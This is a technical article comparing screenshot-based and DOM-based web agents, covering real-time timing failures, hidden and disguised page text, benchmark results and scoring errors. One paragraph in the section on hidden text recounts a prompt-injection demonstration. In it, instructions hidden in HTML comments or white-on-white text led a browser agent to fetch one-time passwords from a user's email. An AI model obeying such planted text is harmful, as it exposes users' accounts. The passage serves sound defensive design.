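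Displaced Button is the task most like an ordinary web page. The agent sees a form with a "Continue" button, and two seconds later a notice appears above the button and pushes it down. Clicks at the old position hit the notice and failed in all 100 trials, while clicks at the updated position succeeded in all 100. The agent had chosen the right button in both cases and only needed new coordinates.

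The updates come from Chronotope, the researchers' own controller, which keeps taking in screenshots while the model chooses an action. Chronotope checks the proposed action against the newest screenshot before committing to it. The median update takes 1.2 milliseconds. Chronotope can't help with the trading signal, where the model has to choose a different action.

These results show that outdated coordinates caused the misses, but they don't provide a fix for arbitrary websites, because the tasks are artificial and each has its own update method. Finding one balloon or one "Continue" button is much easier than finding the right "Select" button among twenty flights. The method also worked less well with the smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B, raising its success rate on the balloon at 8 pixels per second from 0% to 69%.

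Chronotope also responds faster than Agent S3, an agent framework that makes separate model calls to reflect on its progress and locate targets. With the same 27-billion-parameter model and an 8-second limit, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. With a 16-second limit, Chronotope succeeded in 100% of trials and Agent S3 in 88%. Chronotope cut the median delay by 85.5%, and 61.4 of those percentage points came from having the model write less. In a separate comparison, moving the controller's work to the graphics card saved only about 2.4%. Shortening what the model writes at each step is therefore the best place to start when an agent is slow.

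### The strongest models under a running clock

In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 30 web tasks and 20 games that keep changing, such as a live auction and a cinema booking page where seats sell out. The models received a screenshot with numbered elements and a description of each, so pointing accuracy was not the main difficulty.

When the environment was paused during each model call, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. When it kept running, they completed 14% and 24%, respectively. GPT-6 Astra did best in real time, completing 44% of the tasks, and it succeeded on all three attempts for 36% of them.

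Slow servers explain only part of the drop. Tang and colleagues also ran the tasks on a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model generated, however long the server took. Opus 5 scored 30% and Gemini 34%, still less than half of what they scored when the task waited for them. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the task waited, but had mixed effects when it didn't. Speed alone wasn't enough either, since Jev 1.13 answered in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts.

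Most websites are more forgiving than these tasks. People completed only 7.3% of the web tasks, perhaps because they needed more time to read unfamiliar rules, while GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2%. People did better in the games, 72.0% to 31.7%. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action.

### Finding the button again just before the click

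A harness could use a fast detector to keep up with changes to a web page, much as Chronotope uses special-purpose updates for balloons. The language model takes seconds to choose an element, but OmniParser's detector took about 6 milliseconds on a full screenshot. After the model answers, the harness could therefore take a new screenshot, find the chosen element again and click its new position.

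The harness would need to store more than the box number to find the chosen element in a new screenshot, because the number may be different there. It could store the element's text, size and appearance, along with any words in the same row or card. If exactly one box in the new screenshot matches, the harness clicks its center. If none or several match, it gives the new screenshot to the model.

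OCR would take most of the extra time. In OmniParser's demonstration, it took 0.35 seconds on the full screenshot, but the harness could run it on just the likely boxes. Even with half a second between the new screenshot and the click, the 36-pixel button could move at up to 36 pixels per second and the click would still hit it.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with a general-purpose detector on ordinary web pages. The Displaced Button result is the closest. It shows how much there is to gain when the harness finds the right element, but how often a detector would find it is unknown. A detector with a recall of 0.95 might find the button in the first screenshot and miss it in the second, although the two results would be strongly correlated if the button looked the same in both.

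Simple image matching may not be a reliable substitute. In *OpenGCUA* (2026), an open computer-use project, the agent's instructions describe searching the screen for a saved picture as "brittle" and "a last resort". A button can change color when the mouse passes over it, and a saved picture of one "Delete" link also matches every other "Delete" link.

*EchoPath* (2026), a system that repeats tasks it has done before, finds remembered targets by giving a model the current screenshot, a description of the target and sometimes cropped pictures of it. If the target is missing or ambiguous, the model must return no coordinates. This rule would also suit a detector, but a model call is slow for a check just before the agent acts, because the page can change again during the call.

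Lists that reorder are the hardest case. Suppose the agent chooses "Delete" beside the third email, and then a new message pushes everything down one row. The third "Delete" link now belongs to a different email, and a harness that looks for the nearest matching link will click it without any sign of an error. To avoid this, the harness has to match the sender and subject in the row as well as the link.

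Finding the same button also doesn't prove that clicking it is still right. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that decides to buy because the price is within the user's budget. The price then rises while the "Buy" button stays where it is. The harness should read the price again before such a click and compare it with the one the model used.

Jiang and colleagues' program monitors the DOM and the page layout while the model is choosing an action. If something that could affect the action changes, the program cancels the action and alerts the user instead of searching for the target. This shortens the period in which a change can go undetected from several seconds to about a tenth of a second. A screenshot agent could compare the area around its target in the old and new screenshots, and search for the target only if they differ. That would detect a banner or a moved button, but not a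 price that changed elsewhere on the page.

### Notices that come and go between screenshots

Updating coordinates doesn't help if the agent never saw the target. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, collected documented time limits from real systems, including these:

| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| Short or long pop-up message ("toast") on Android | 2 or 3.5 seconds |
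| Pop-up message in Bootstrap, a toolkit for building websites | 5 seconds by default |
| Notification banner in Windows 11 | 5 seconds |
| Chance to extend a session under web accessibility rules | 20 seconds |
| One-time login code | 30 seconds |

An agent that takes a screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds can miss a brief Android message. A login code that changes every 30 seconds lasts much longer, but the agent may read it just before it changes. If the agent reads the code at a random moment and takes 5 seconds to enter it, the code has about a one in six chance (5/30) of changing before the agent finishes.

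In *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, Li and Shi (2026) added a program that samples the screen about three times a second between the agent's steps. It transcribes speech and keeps up to five frames in which something changed. The model writes a short description of what is new, and this text stays in its history after the harness drops the images.

They tested it on DynaCU-Bench, their set of 100 browser tasks in which something moves, disappears or speaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 38 tasks to 82, but 19 of the 44 extra successes came from a better-organized prompt that included a list of the page's elements from the DOM. Many of the others depended on sound. The two groups of tasks most relevant to timing gave opposite results, with ten tasks in each:

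| Model | Notices, screenshots only | Notices, full system | Games, screenshots only | Games, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fara-7B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The extra observation let most of the models see notices they would have missed, but it also took time, which made some models act too late in the games. With ten tasks and one run per cell, a difference of one or two tasks means little. Still, the pattern is consistent with the restarts in ChronotopeGym, where newer information didn't help if getting it delayed the action too much.

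The choice of frames made no measurable difference. Before Li and Shi added speech and written descriptions, Claude had between 56 and 58 successes with each of five selection methods, including random selection. A builder can therefore start with a simple pixel comparison to choose frames. Adding more images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points, while adding transcribed speech raised it by 12.

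*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also studies evidence that disappears between screenshots. Its benchmark, DynamicGUIBench, has 149 desktop and browser tasks. In one, an instruction to click "Refresh" because of a cache error appears briefly, and agents that missed it kept clicking "Login". The best existing agent in the comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks. The paper's own system, which selects useful frames from a screen recording and has a second model review progress, completed 22.1%.

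Some DynamicGUIBench tasks involve lists that change, so the agent has to choose by price, rank or date instead of position. The reported percentages are consistent with 22 such tasks, of which Qwen3-VL-8B completed 3 and the new system 5. Simply adding one evenly sampled frame resulted in 7 completed tasks, so these results don't show that careful frame selection helps with lists. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a click arrives too late.

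Dong and colleagues instead studied agents that respond too late. In their main test, a prompt appears briefly and asks for one of three keys. An ordinary agent took about 567 milliseconds to see the prompt and respond. Their method has the model prepare a response to each possible prompt while the screen is quiet. When the prompt appears, the same model only has to pick one of the prepared responses, which took about 325 milliseconds. When agents had 650 milliseconds to respond, the method raised the number of successes from 21 to 33 out of 42 trials. Agents that planned ahead but still wrote out their action after the prompt appeared never succeeded, so prediction helped only when it left less work to do after the prompt appeared.

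To prepare, the agent needs the screen to stay unchanged for about 2.4 seconds, and it must know the possible responses in advance. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, the prepared agent completed 6 and the ordinary one 7. The four that only the prepared agent completed were all dashboard tasks with deadlines and predictable responses. The five that only the ordinary agent completed required several steps or depended on a value or position that appeared late.

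A prepared response can't include the coordinates of a button that isn't on the screen yet. Dong and colleagues leave this problem for later work, but a detector might solve it. The model could prepare "click Dismiss if a session warning appears", and the detector and OCR could locate the button when the warning appears. Dong and colleagues suggest using OCR or image templates to recognize the easier events.

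Any system that prepares its responses in advance should do nothing when it doesn't recognize an event. In a version of the test with five possible keys, the planner could prepare up to seven responses, and it often used the spare ones to assign a default key to an "unknown prompt". The agent then pressed a wrong key in 15 of 42 trials. When the planner was limited to five responses, the agent pressed no wrong keys.

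## How screenshot agents compare with agents that read the page's code

When a banner pushes a button down the page, a screenshot agent may click where the button used to be. An agent that reads the page's code can name the button instead, and the browser finds it at the moment of the click. But the code can mislead an agent, sometimes in ways that would be obvious from a screenshot.

Few published comparisons test an agent that uses only screenshots against one that uses only the page's code. WebVoyager works mainly from screenshots but takes its numbered boxes from the DOM. Browser Use parses the HTML but can also send the model a marked screenshot. The compared agents also often run on different models, which can affect the score far more than the choice between screenshots and code.

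### Text that only one design can read

The DOM can include text that visitors never see, and it may lack words that a screenshot shows inside pictures and videos.

Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website filled with advertisements. They ran Browser Use with three models and compared it with OpenAI's Operator, which works from pixels. In one series of tests, they changed the markup of the subscription banners and counted the runs, out of ten, in which the agent clicked one:

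| What the banner contained | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture with "Order Now" drawn on it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A real HTML button over the picture | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A description in an `aria-label` or similar attribute | 0 | 4 | 10 | Not tested |
| A sentence placed off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 | Not tested |

The Browser Use agents ignored a button that existed only as pixels, but most responded once the invitation was in the page's code. The invisible sentence worked best, and an agent that sees only screenshots could not have read it. It is harder to tell why Operator never clicked the banners. It always used a "Subscribe" link in the page header that led to the same offer, so it may have read the banners and had no need to click them.

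The agents rarely found a discount code that appeared for two seconds in a 12-second video. Browser Use found it in one of ten runs with GPT-4o, when the agent happened to be on the page at the right time, and never with the other models. Operator never found it, because no single frame showed both the shop's name and the code. When the researchers added hidden text describing the video, all the Browser Use agents used the text and ignored the video.

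In another test, the code was on the third slide of a carousel. Claude found it in every run with Browser Use, but only because it was slow enough for the slide to appear. The faster models left before then. Operator succeeded every time by using the carousel's controls to reach the right slide, so it didn't depend on timing.

Hidden text is also a security risk. *Building Browser Agents* describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave where attackers hid instructions in HTML comments or in white text on a white background. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarize the page, it followed the instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. A screenshot agent can't read either kind of text, but it may still obey visible malicious instructions.

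A DOM agent can in principle read content below the visible part of the page, but it may not use this advantage. Nitu and colleagues placed a combined print and digital offer one screen down the page. None of the Browser Use agents retrieved it, because each chose the first offer that roughly fitted the request. List items that load only on scrolling are also missing from the DOM until the page is scrolled.

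### Where the code misleads

The DOM is least useful when a program draws its own interface. *Building Browser Agents* names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as programs that work mainly on a canvas. The screenshot agents that scored 98% on browser-based office work had no access to the documents' code.

Ordinary pages have gaps too. According to *Building Browser Agents*, even well-known form builders leave the buttons that open date pickers or dropdowns unlabeled. Some sites put a field's help text at the end of the page's code, with nothing to connect it to the field. An agent reading the tree then finds the text hundreds of lines away from the field, although the two appear side by side on screen.

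Labels in a page's code can also be wrong. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected training data for agents from websites, desktop programs and phones, and *ScaleCUA* describes many faults in the element lists they extracted. For example, some developers mark ordinary images with `role=button`, so a list built from the code includes buttons that do nothing. A pixel detector can also mistake a picture of a button for a real one, because the two look alike.

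Hidden or covered elements are another common problem. A closed menu may keep all its items in the DOM, and a page under a dialog keeps all its buttons. Liu and colleagues filter these out by checking that each element has a sensible position, that its style doesn't hide it, and that it is the topmost element at its center. Some invisible elements still got through. The center test can also remove a usable element, such as a wide link with a small badge over its middle.

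Some sites disguise digits with a special font, so a screenshot may show "4,218" where the code contains unrelated characters. Han found a line in which only 3.5% of the text was disguised, but that part was the value the task asked for, so discarding every suspicious line would have lost the answer. WebFovea's text lookup instead replaces each disguised character with a question mark and reports how many it replaced. This signals that the model has to read the number from the picture.

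An element list can also fail to match the screenshot taken alongside it, because extracting the list takes time and the page may change before the harness takes the picture. Liu and colleagues give the example of a video player whose control bar hides itself. If the bar disappears between the two captures, the list includes a "Pause" button that isn't in the picture. They wait for the page to settle and keep the mouse over the player so that the bar stays visible, but they still call changing content a core challenge.

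The positions in a list can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that some programs on Ubuntu had accessibility trees that gave shifted coordinates for every element just after launch. A few random clicks in the window corrected them. The fault was in desktop programs, but it shows why a harness that combines structural data with screenshots should test whether the two line up.

### Very long pages and stronger models

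*Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports that pages in Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded tasks on 137 real websites, have 2,473 DOM nodes on average. Much of this markup only wraps the content. In one example from *Building Browser Agents*, a text field labeled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of the accessibility tree.

*Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) presents D2Snap, a program that shortens the DOM much as software shrinks a picture. It merges nested containers, drops the attributes that seem least useful, and removes the least central sentences from longer texts. It leaves buttons, links and fields unchanged.

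One test gave GPT-4o 52 page snapshots from 18 tasks and asked it to name the elements that would move the task forward. The raw DOM exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens in 42% of cases, while every shortened version fitted, at about 21,000 tokens on average. GPT-4o succeeded on 38 snapshots (73%) with the shortened DOM and 35 (67%) with marked screenshots. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the shortened DOM being 14 percentage points worse to 26 points better, so the test doesn't show which is better.

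The screenshots in this comparison came with marks and text that followed Browser Use's method, so they weren't pure pixels either. GPT-4o still succeeded on 32 snapshots with that text alone. The picture may have added so little because the dataset's screenshots covered whole pages, and the service shrinks large images. Flattening the page into plain text with the buttons left in place had a clearer effect. It cut success to 46%, so the nesting of elements seems to give the model useful information.

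Giving an agent a shorter version of the page doesn't always help. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested 15 model configurations on the same 330 workplace tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark on the ServiceNow platform, varying only what the models were shown of each page. The HTML averaged about 57,000 tokens per step, compared with 6,700 for the accessibility tree.

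| Tasks completed | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 46.7% | 38.8% | No image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4% | 27.6% | No image input |

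The fuller HTML helped the stronger models and hurt most of the weaker ones. The smallest model in this table often named elements that didn't exist when it was given the longer input. GPT-5.1 didn't, and HTML helped it more when it reasoned for longer.

The gain came mostly from a few kinds of task. Of Claude's 14.6 points, 11.8 came from filtering lists, where it solved about 39 more of the 60 tasks. The accessibility tree may have left out something that ServiceNow's filter controls need. On forms, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with HTML. Assuming a 15-point gain on another site would therefore be risky. The published results include no agent that used screenshots alone.

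### Naming an element or finding it in the picture

With DOM access, the model outputs "click element 14" and the harness clicks that element, however small it is. A screenshot agent has to recognize the control, then point to it or choose its box. Both methods can fail on calendar cells 24 pixels across. *Building Browser Agents* reports that vision models in 2025 often missed these cells, and that numbering every date made the screenshot unreadable because the labels overlapped.

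*Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (Ianta and Stroulia, 2026) provides the closest comparison of the two designs using a current model. The study ran Agent-E, which reads the DOM, and WebVoyager on 45 tasks in Canvas, a learning platform used by universities. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and attempted each task five times. A script checked the requests that reached the server to determine whether each attempt had succeeded. The study also introduced OdoBot, an agent that follows paths learned from recorded demonstrations.

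| Agent | Input | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | DOM | 85.3% | 35,200 |
| OdoBot | Recorded paths and small parts of the DOM | 76.4% | 19,900 |
| WebVoyager | Screenshots, 1920 by 1080 | 72.9% | 101,500 |
| WebVoyager | Screenshots, 1280 by 720 | 67.6% | 69,900 |
| WebVoyager | Screenshots, 854 by 480 | 34.7% | 56,300 |

Agent-E completed between five and six more tasks per run than WebVoyager did at its best resolution, because Agent-E was better at operating controls. WebVoyager failed 8 or 9 tasks because it couldn't operate a control, often a checkbox or a group of radio buttons that it didn't recognize, while Agent-E failed only 1 or 2 for that reason. Agent-E's lead would have been larger if it hadn't refused 3 or 4 tasks, mostly because they involved taking a quiz for a student.

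According to the paper's text, Agent-E failed 10 to 13 tasks per run, but a success rate of 85.3% means between six and seven failures. The lower figure fits the listed causes better.

These results come from a single site, and the tasks suited a DOM agent. Ianta and Stroulia left out file uploads, outside plug-ins and tasks that only ask for information. WebVoyager was also designed for GPT-4V and chooses numbered boxes taken from the DOM, so the study didn't test how well a 2026 model would do by pointing directly. The results do show that lowering the resolution to save tokens can sharply reduce success. Going from 1280 by 720 to 854 by 480 saved 19% of the tokens but cut success by almost half.

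### What waiting for an element can and can't solve

Access to the DOM makes some loading problems much easier to handle. If the agent needs a "Continue" button, the harness can wait until an element with that name appears. Automation tools also check an element's state before acting on it. Enomoto and colleagues recorded the actions that Playwright rejected and the reasons, such as the element being hidden, disabled or covered by another. A screenshot agent that clicks a disabled button usually gets no error message.

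The presence of an element doesn't mean that its content has arrived:

| State of the page | Does DOM access help? |
|---|---|
| The button doesn't exist yet | Yes, the harness can wait for it by name |
| The button exists but is hidden, disabled or covered | Yes, the browser can report this |
| A banner has pushed the button down | Yes, the browser uses its current position |
| The results list exists but is empty | Partly, since the harness can wait for a first row, but a search with no matches never produces one |
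| Four of eleven flights have arrived | No, unless the page shows how many to expect |
| The button is visible but its script hasn't loaded | Usually not |
| The next question has replaced the last one in the same place | Not if the agent identifies the question by its place |

Kara and colleagues created buttons without working scripts by delaying the scripts, and this caused problems for code-reading agents too. Liu and colleagues' extraction code looks for click listeners, the pieces of script that respond to a click, so a missing listener might reveal such a button. But many sites attach one listener to a large container to handle every click inside it, so a working button may also have no listener of its own.

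OdoBot ran into the last problem in the table when it worked on Canvas quizzes. It identifies an element by its xpath, which describes the element's path through the DOM. After a click on "next question", question two could appear at the same xpath as question one. Waiting for an element at that xpath would therefore have succeeded at once, possibly while the old question was still there.

DOM changes are also an imperfect sign that an action worked. Kwon and Lee examined 12,009 consecutive pairs of actions in Mind2Web that stayed on one page. In 52.9% of these steps, the action added or removed no elements. Most of the steps presumably worked, since they came from recorded demonstrations. Typing into a field, for example, changes its value without adding an element. A harness that checks only for added or removed elements would wrongly report that about half of these steps had no effect.

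### Tokens per step and per task

For a single step, a screenshot often uses fewer tokens than the page's code. The marked screenshots in Schiepanski and Piël's test used about 3,800 tokens on average, less than a fifth as many as the shortened DOM. In Enomoto and colleagues' experiments, adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree added only about 700 tokens per step.

Over a whole task, the order can reverse, as it did when WebVoyager used almost three times as many tokens as Agent-E. A rough formula for the input to a task is

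$$T \approx n\,(b + k \times o)$$

where *n* is the number of steps, *b* the instructions and text history sent at each step, *k* the number of observations the harness keeps, and *o* the size of one observation. WebVoyager keeps three screenshots in the model's input, so it pays for each picture up to three times. Every failed attempt at a checkbox adds another step. Agent-E keeps *o* small by choosing what to extract: the page's text when it needs information, only the input fields when it needs to type, and a full list of controls when it needs to look around.

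Most steps change little of the page, so a DOM agent can also send only the differences. Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 its nine previous observations either in full or as only the changes between them. It completed 58.8% of the tasks either way, but sending only the changes cut the input from about 39,000 tokens per step to about 14,000. In Kwon and Lee's method, a small model divides the accessibility tree into regions and describes what each is for, and the agent's own model then picks the relevant ones to read in full. This shortened GPT-5.1's observations by 30% on WebArena, a benchmark of copied websites, without obvious harm to its success rate, which went from 45.2% to 47.5%.

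OdoBot uses even fewer tokens per task, about 15,000 fewer than Agent-E, but someone has to record the demonstrations, and processing them took 10.3 million tokens. It takes 676 tasks to save that many. A company that submits the same form every day might reach that number, but someone who visits a new site each time never will.

### After a redesign, and outside the browser

A redesign can change a page's code without changing how it looks, or the reverse. For example, the xpath `/html/body/div[2]/span` is the address of a piece of text in the second block of a page. If the site adds an announcement as a new first block, the old second block becomes the third, and the address leads somewhere else or nowhere, though the page may look almost the same to a person. In Ianta and Stroulia's test, one of OdoBot's failures came from a recorded address that no longer worked on the live site.

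Recorded coordinates are just as fragile. *AllSERP* (2026), a project that adds labels to a dataset of Google results pages, redrew HTML saved in 2022 and 2023 in a 2026 browser. Elements shifted from their positions in the original screenshots by a median of about 13 pixels, and by about 45 pixels at the bottom of the page, partly because fonts and browser versions had changed. A click aimed at the center of a button 36 pixels tall would still hit it after a vertical shift of 13 pixels, but would miss after a shift of 45.

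Both of these failures affect agents that reuse stored information. An agent that rereads the page at every step, whether from a screenshot or from code, can adapt to many changes, but it can still miss elements. TargetFinder's recall fell from 84% to 67% on older-looking software, and a DOM agent may lose a button if the new version has no label. A fair test would keep the task the same and change one control, which *WebPageBench* (2026) lets a developer do by rerunning the task with another implementation of that control and comparing the two runs.

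Screenshots work in any program, while structural data varies between systems and even between programs. Liu and colleagues found that the standard Windows interface returned an incomplete tree for the programming tool PyCharm, so they had to use a separate interface for Java programs. On the Mac, the structural data for Apple's System Settings lacked some controls, and iPhones gave no access to the layout at all. They used OmniParser to find the elements in System Settings and on iPhones.

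The usual browser screenshot tools omit native dropdowns and dialogs. Liu and colleagues solve this through the DOM. Their code makes dropdowns expand within the page, where screenshots include them, and replaces native dialogs with HTML lookalikes. These changes help a pixel agent see the options, but they require DOM access, which a pure pixel agent does not use.

### Scores that reflect more than the input

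In 2024, Lu and colleagues reported that OmniParser with GPT-4V did better on Mind2Web than GPT-4V with choices taken from the DOM. The figures below are step success rates, which require the right element and the right action:

| Test set | OmniParser, screenshot only | GPT-4V with DOM choices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar websites | 36.5% | 32.4% | +4.1 |
| Unfamiliar subject areas | 42.0% | 36.8% | +5.2 |
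| New tasks on familiar websites | 39.4% | 40.2% | −0.8 |

Lu and colleagues copied the DOM figures from earlier papers instead of running both methods side by side. They also removed samples with faulty boxes from their own test set. The DOM agent could choose only among elements that a separate trained model had proposed, so it failed whenever that model left out the right one. Each step was scored offline against a recorded demonstration, so a different but valid route counted as wrong. MindAct, an older system that read only HTML but had trained on Mind2Web, is listed at 38.9% on unfamiliar websites, above OmniParser. These results show that an agent using only screenshots could compete with one DOM method in 2024, but not that screenshots were better.

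WebVoyager's original tests on 643 live-site tasks are a better-controlled comparison from the same period. Ianta and Stroulia list its success rates as 59.1% with screenshots and 44.3% with text alone. The screenshot version also received text from the DOM, so the difference measures the effect of adding screenshots to GPT-4's input, not how well GPT-4 performs without the page's code.

Public leaderboards mix in even more differences. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, built a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. Its hardest part requires agents to operate a site and return a correct answer, and people verify the leaderboard scores for it. Han reproduces these:

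| Agent | Model | Main input | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Pixels | 47% |
| Kimi Agent | Kimi K3 | Not stated | 28% |
| Google Computer Use | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pixels | 21% |
| Claude Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pixels | 16% |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | DOM | 11% |
| Agent-E | GPT-4o | DOM | 9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Its own, 7 billion parameters | Pixels | 8% |
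| SeeAct | GPT-4o | Screenshot and HTML choices | 6% |

Pixel agents rank highest among the agents whose input is known, but both DOM agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Claude Computer Use gained 31 points when its model changed from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8, while still working from pixels. That gain is about ten times the 3-point gap between the best DOM agent and the worst pixel agent.

The order was different on the WebVoyager benchmark. Bhathal and Gupta list Browser Use at 89.1%, Claude Computer Use at 77.5%, Agent-E at 73.1% and Operator at 61.0%, though some agents were tested on a filtered set of tasks. Agent-E read the DOM on all three benchmarks, but scored 73% on WebVoyager, 9% on WebRetriever and 85% on Canvas. Differences in the tasks and the model account for most of that spread.

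### How large a difference has to be

Benchmarks also score some runs incorrectly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people checked 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 23 runs (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected its solution. In the other 7, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery.

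If *S* is an agent's score and *w* the share of its failures that were really successes, the corrected score is

$$S + w(1 - S)$$

For an agent that scored 60%, the 16 rejected solutions in 150 runs (10.7%) imply a corrected score of about 64%. If the same correction applied to two agents, the gap between them would shrink slightly but their order wouldn't change. The danger is that a checker may reject one design's solutions more often, for example because that agent takes an unusual route. The interval for rejected solutions runs from 6.7% to 16.6%. If one agent were at the bottom of that range and the other at the top, scoring errors alone could produce a gap of

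$$0.40 \times (0.166 - 0.067) \approx 4 \text{ points}$$

At scores around 20%, where there are more failures to misjudge, it would be about 8 points.

Two agents that both succeed about 60% of the time can also easily score up to about 14 points apart by chance when tested on separate samples of 100 tasks, or about 5 points apart with 643 tasks. With the allowance for scoring errors added, a gap below about 18 points on 100 tasks, or 9 points on 643, means little. Running both agents on the same tasks can lower these thresholds, because some tasks are hard for all agents.

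By this standard, WebVoyager's 15-point gain from pictures and GPT-5.1's gain from HTML are both real. The audit also found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, the benchmark behind the HTML result, whereas 21.7% of the failure verdicts from WebArena were wrong. OmniParser's lead of 4 to 5 points on Mind2Web and D2Snap's lead of three snapshots are both too small to be conclusive. Agent-E's 12-point lead on Canvas falls between these cases. It has a clear cause, because WebVoyager couldn't operate some of the controls, but it comes from 45 tasks on one site and may not carry over to others.

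The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks accept a run that should have failed. Those errors would matter just as much for a comparison.

### Using both

Most of the failures above affect only one of the two inputs, and this is the practical case for combining them. Suppose the DOM provides a usable entry for 95% of the elements an agent needs, and a pixel detector finds 84%. If their misses were independent, both would miss an element in only

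$$0.05 \times 0.16 = 0.008$$

or 0.8% of cases. Real misses overlap somewhat, since an unlabeled icon is hard for both, but a canvas button and a tiny labeled link each defeat only one of them.

A hybrid agent can start with the accessibility tree and take a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. *Building Browser Agents* describes a commercial agent of this kind that completed about 85% of 53 challenges on the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% for earlier browser agents and 95.7% for people. The agent's developer reported this result, and the earlier agents differed from it in much more than their input, so the rise from 50% to 85% doesn't measure how much the hybrid input adds.

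Sending both the screenshot and the accessibility tree at every step is simpler. In Enomoto and colleagues' tests, adding a screenshot to the tree raised the success rate by 1.2 to 6.7 points for the proprietary models that accept images. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, but all five differences were positive, and the screenshot added only 700 tokens per step.

WebFovea combines screenshots with the page's code. Its model decides what to do from pixels, and its harness uses the DOM to act and to check the result. This keeps most hidden text away from the model while letting the harness set a dropdown exactly. A builder could instead start from the element list and use a detector to fill its gaps, as Liu and colleagues did for the Mac's System Settings.

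An agent with access to the DOM can also compare the price there with the OCR result before paying. If the two differ, the cause may be an OCR error, a disguised font, or text in the code that never appears on the screen.

A hybrid agent's screenshot and DOM have to show the page at the same moment. A harness can record the DOM just before and just after the screenshot and try again if something relevant changed in between. Otherwise the agent may combine a button from one state of the page with a price from another, which would not happen with either input alone.

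### Which input for which page

A builder can program the harness to use either screenshots or the page's code, depending on the page. For instance, the harness can measure how much of the window a canvas or video covers and rely on screenshots when the share is large. The recommendations below follow from the mechanisms and tests above, though no single experiment has compared all these cases.

| Kind of page | Input to start with | Reason |
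|---|---|---|
| Well-labeled forms and settings | Accessibility tree | Short, exact, and no pointing needed |
| Complex lists with filters and sorting | HTML for a strong model, the tree for a weak one | The tree may omit details, but weak models get lost in long HTML |
| Calendars with many small cells | DOM or accessibility tree | Small cells are easy to misclick, and numbered labels overlap |
| Unlabeled icons | Tree and screenshot | The picture shows what the icon looks like, and the code gives an exact target |
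| Canvas programs and remote desktops | Screenshot | The code doesn't describe the controls |
| Native dropdowns | DOM, or the keyboard if there is no DOM access | The options may be missing from the screenshot |
| Pages with dialogs or overlapping layers | Screenshot, with a DOM check of the topmost element | The picture shows what is covered |
| Numbers in a disguised font | Screenshot | The code contains the wrong characters |
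| Videos and carousels | Several screenshots, plus any text description | One picture may miss the relevant moment |
| Pages whose hidden text may be hostile | Screenshot, or a DOM without its invisible text | The model shouldn't read what the user can't see |
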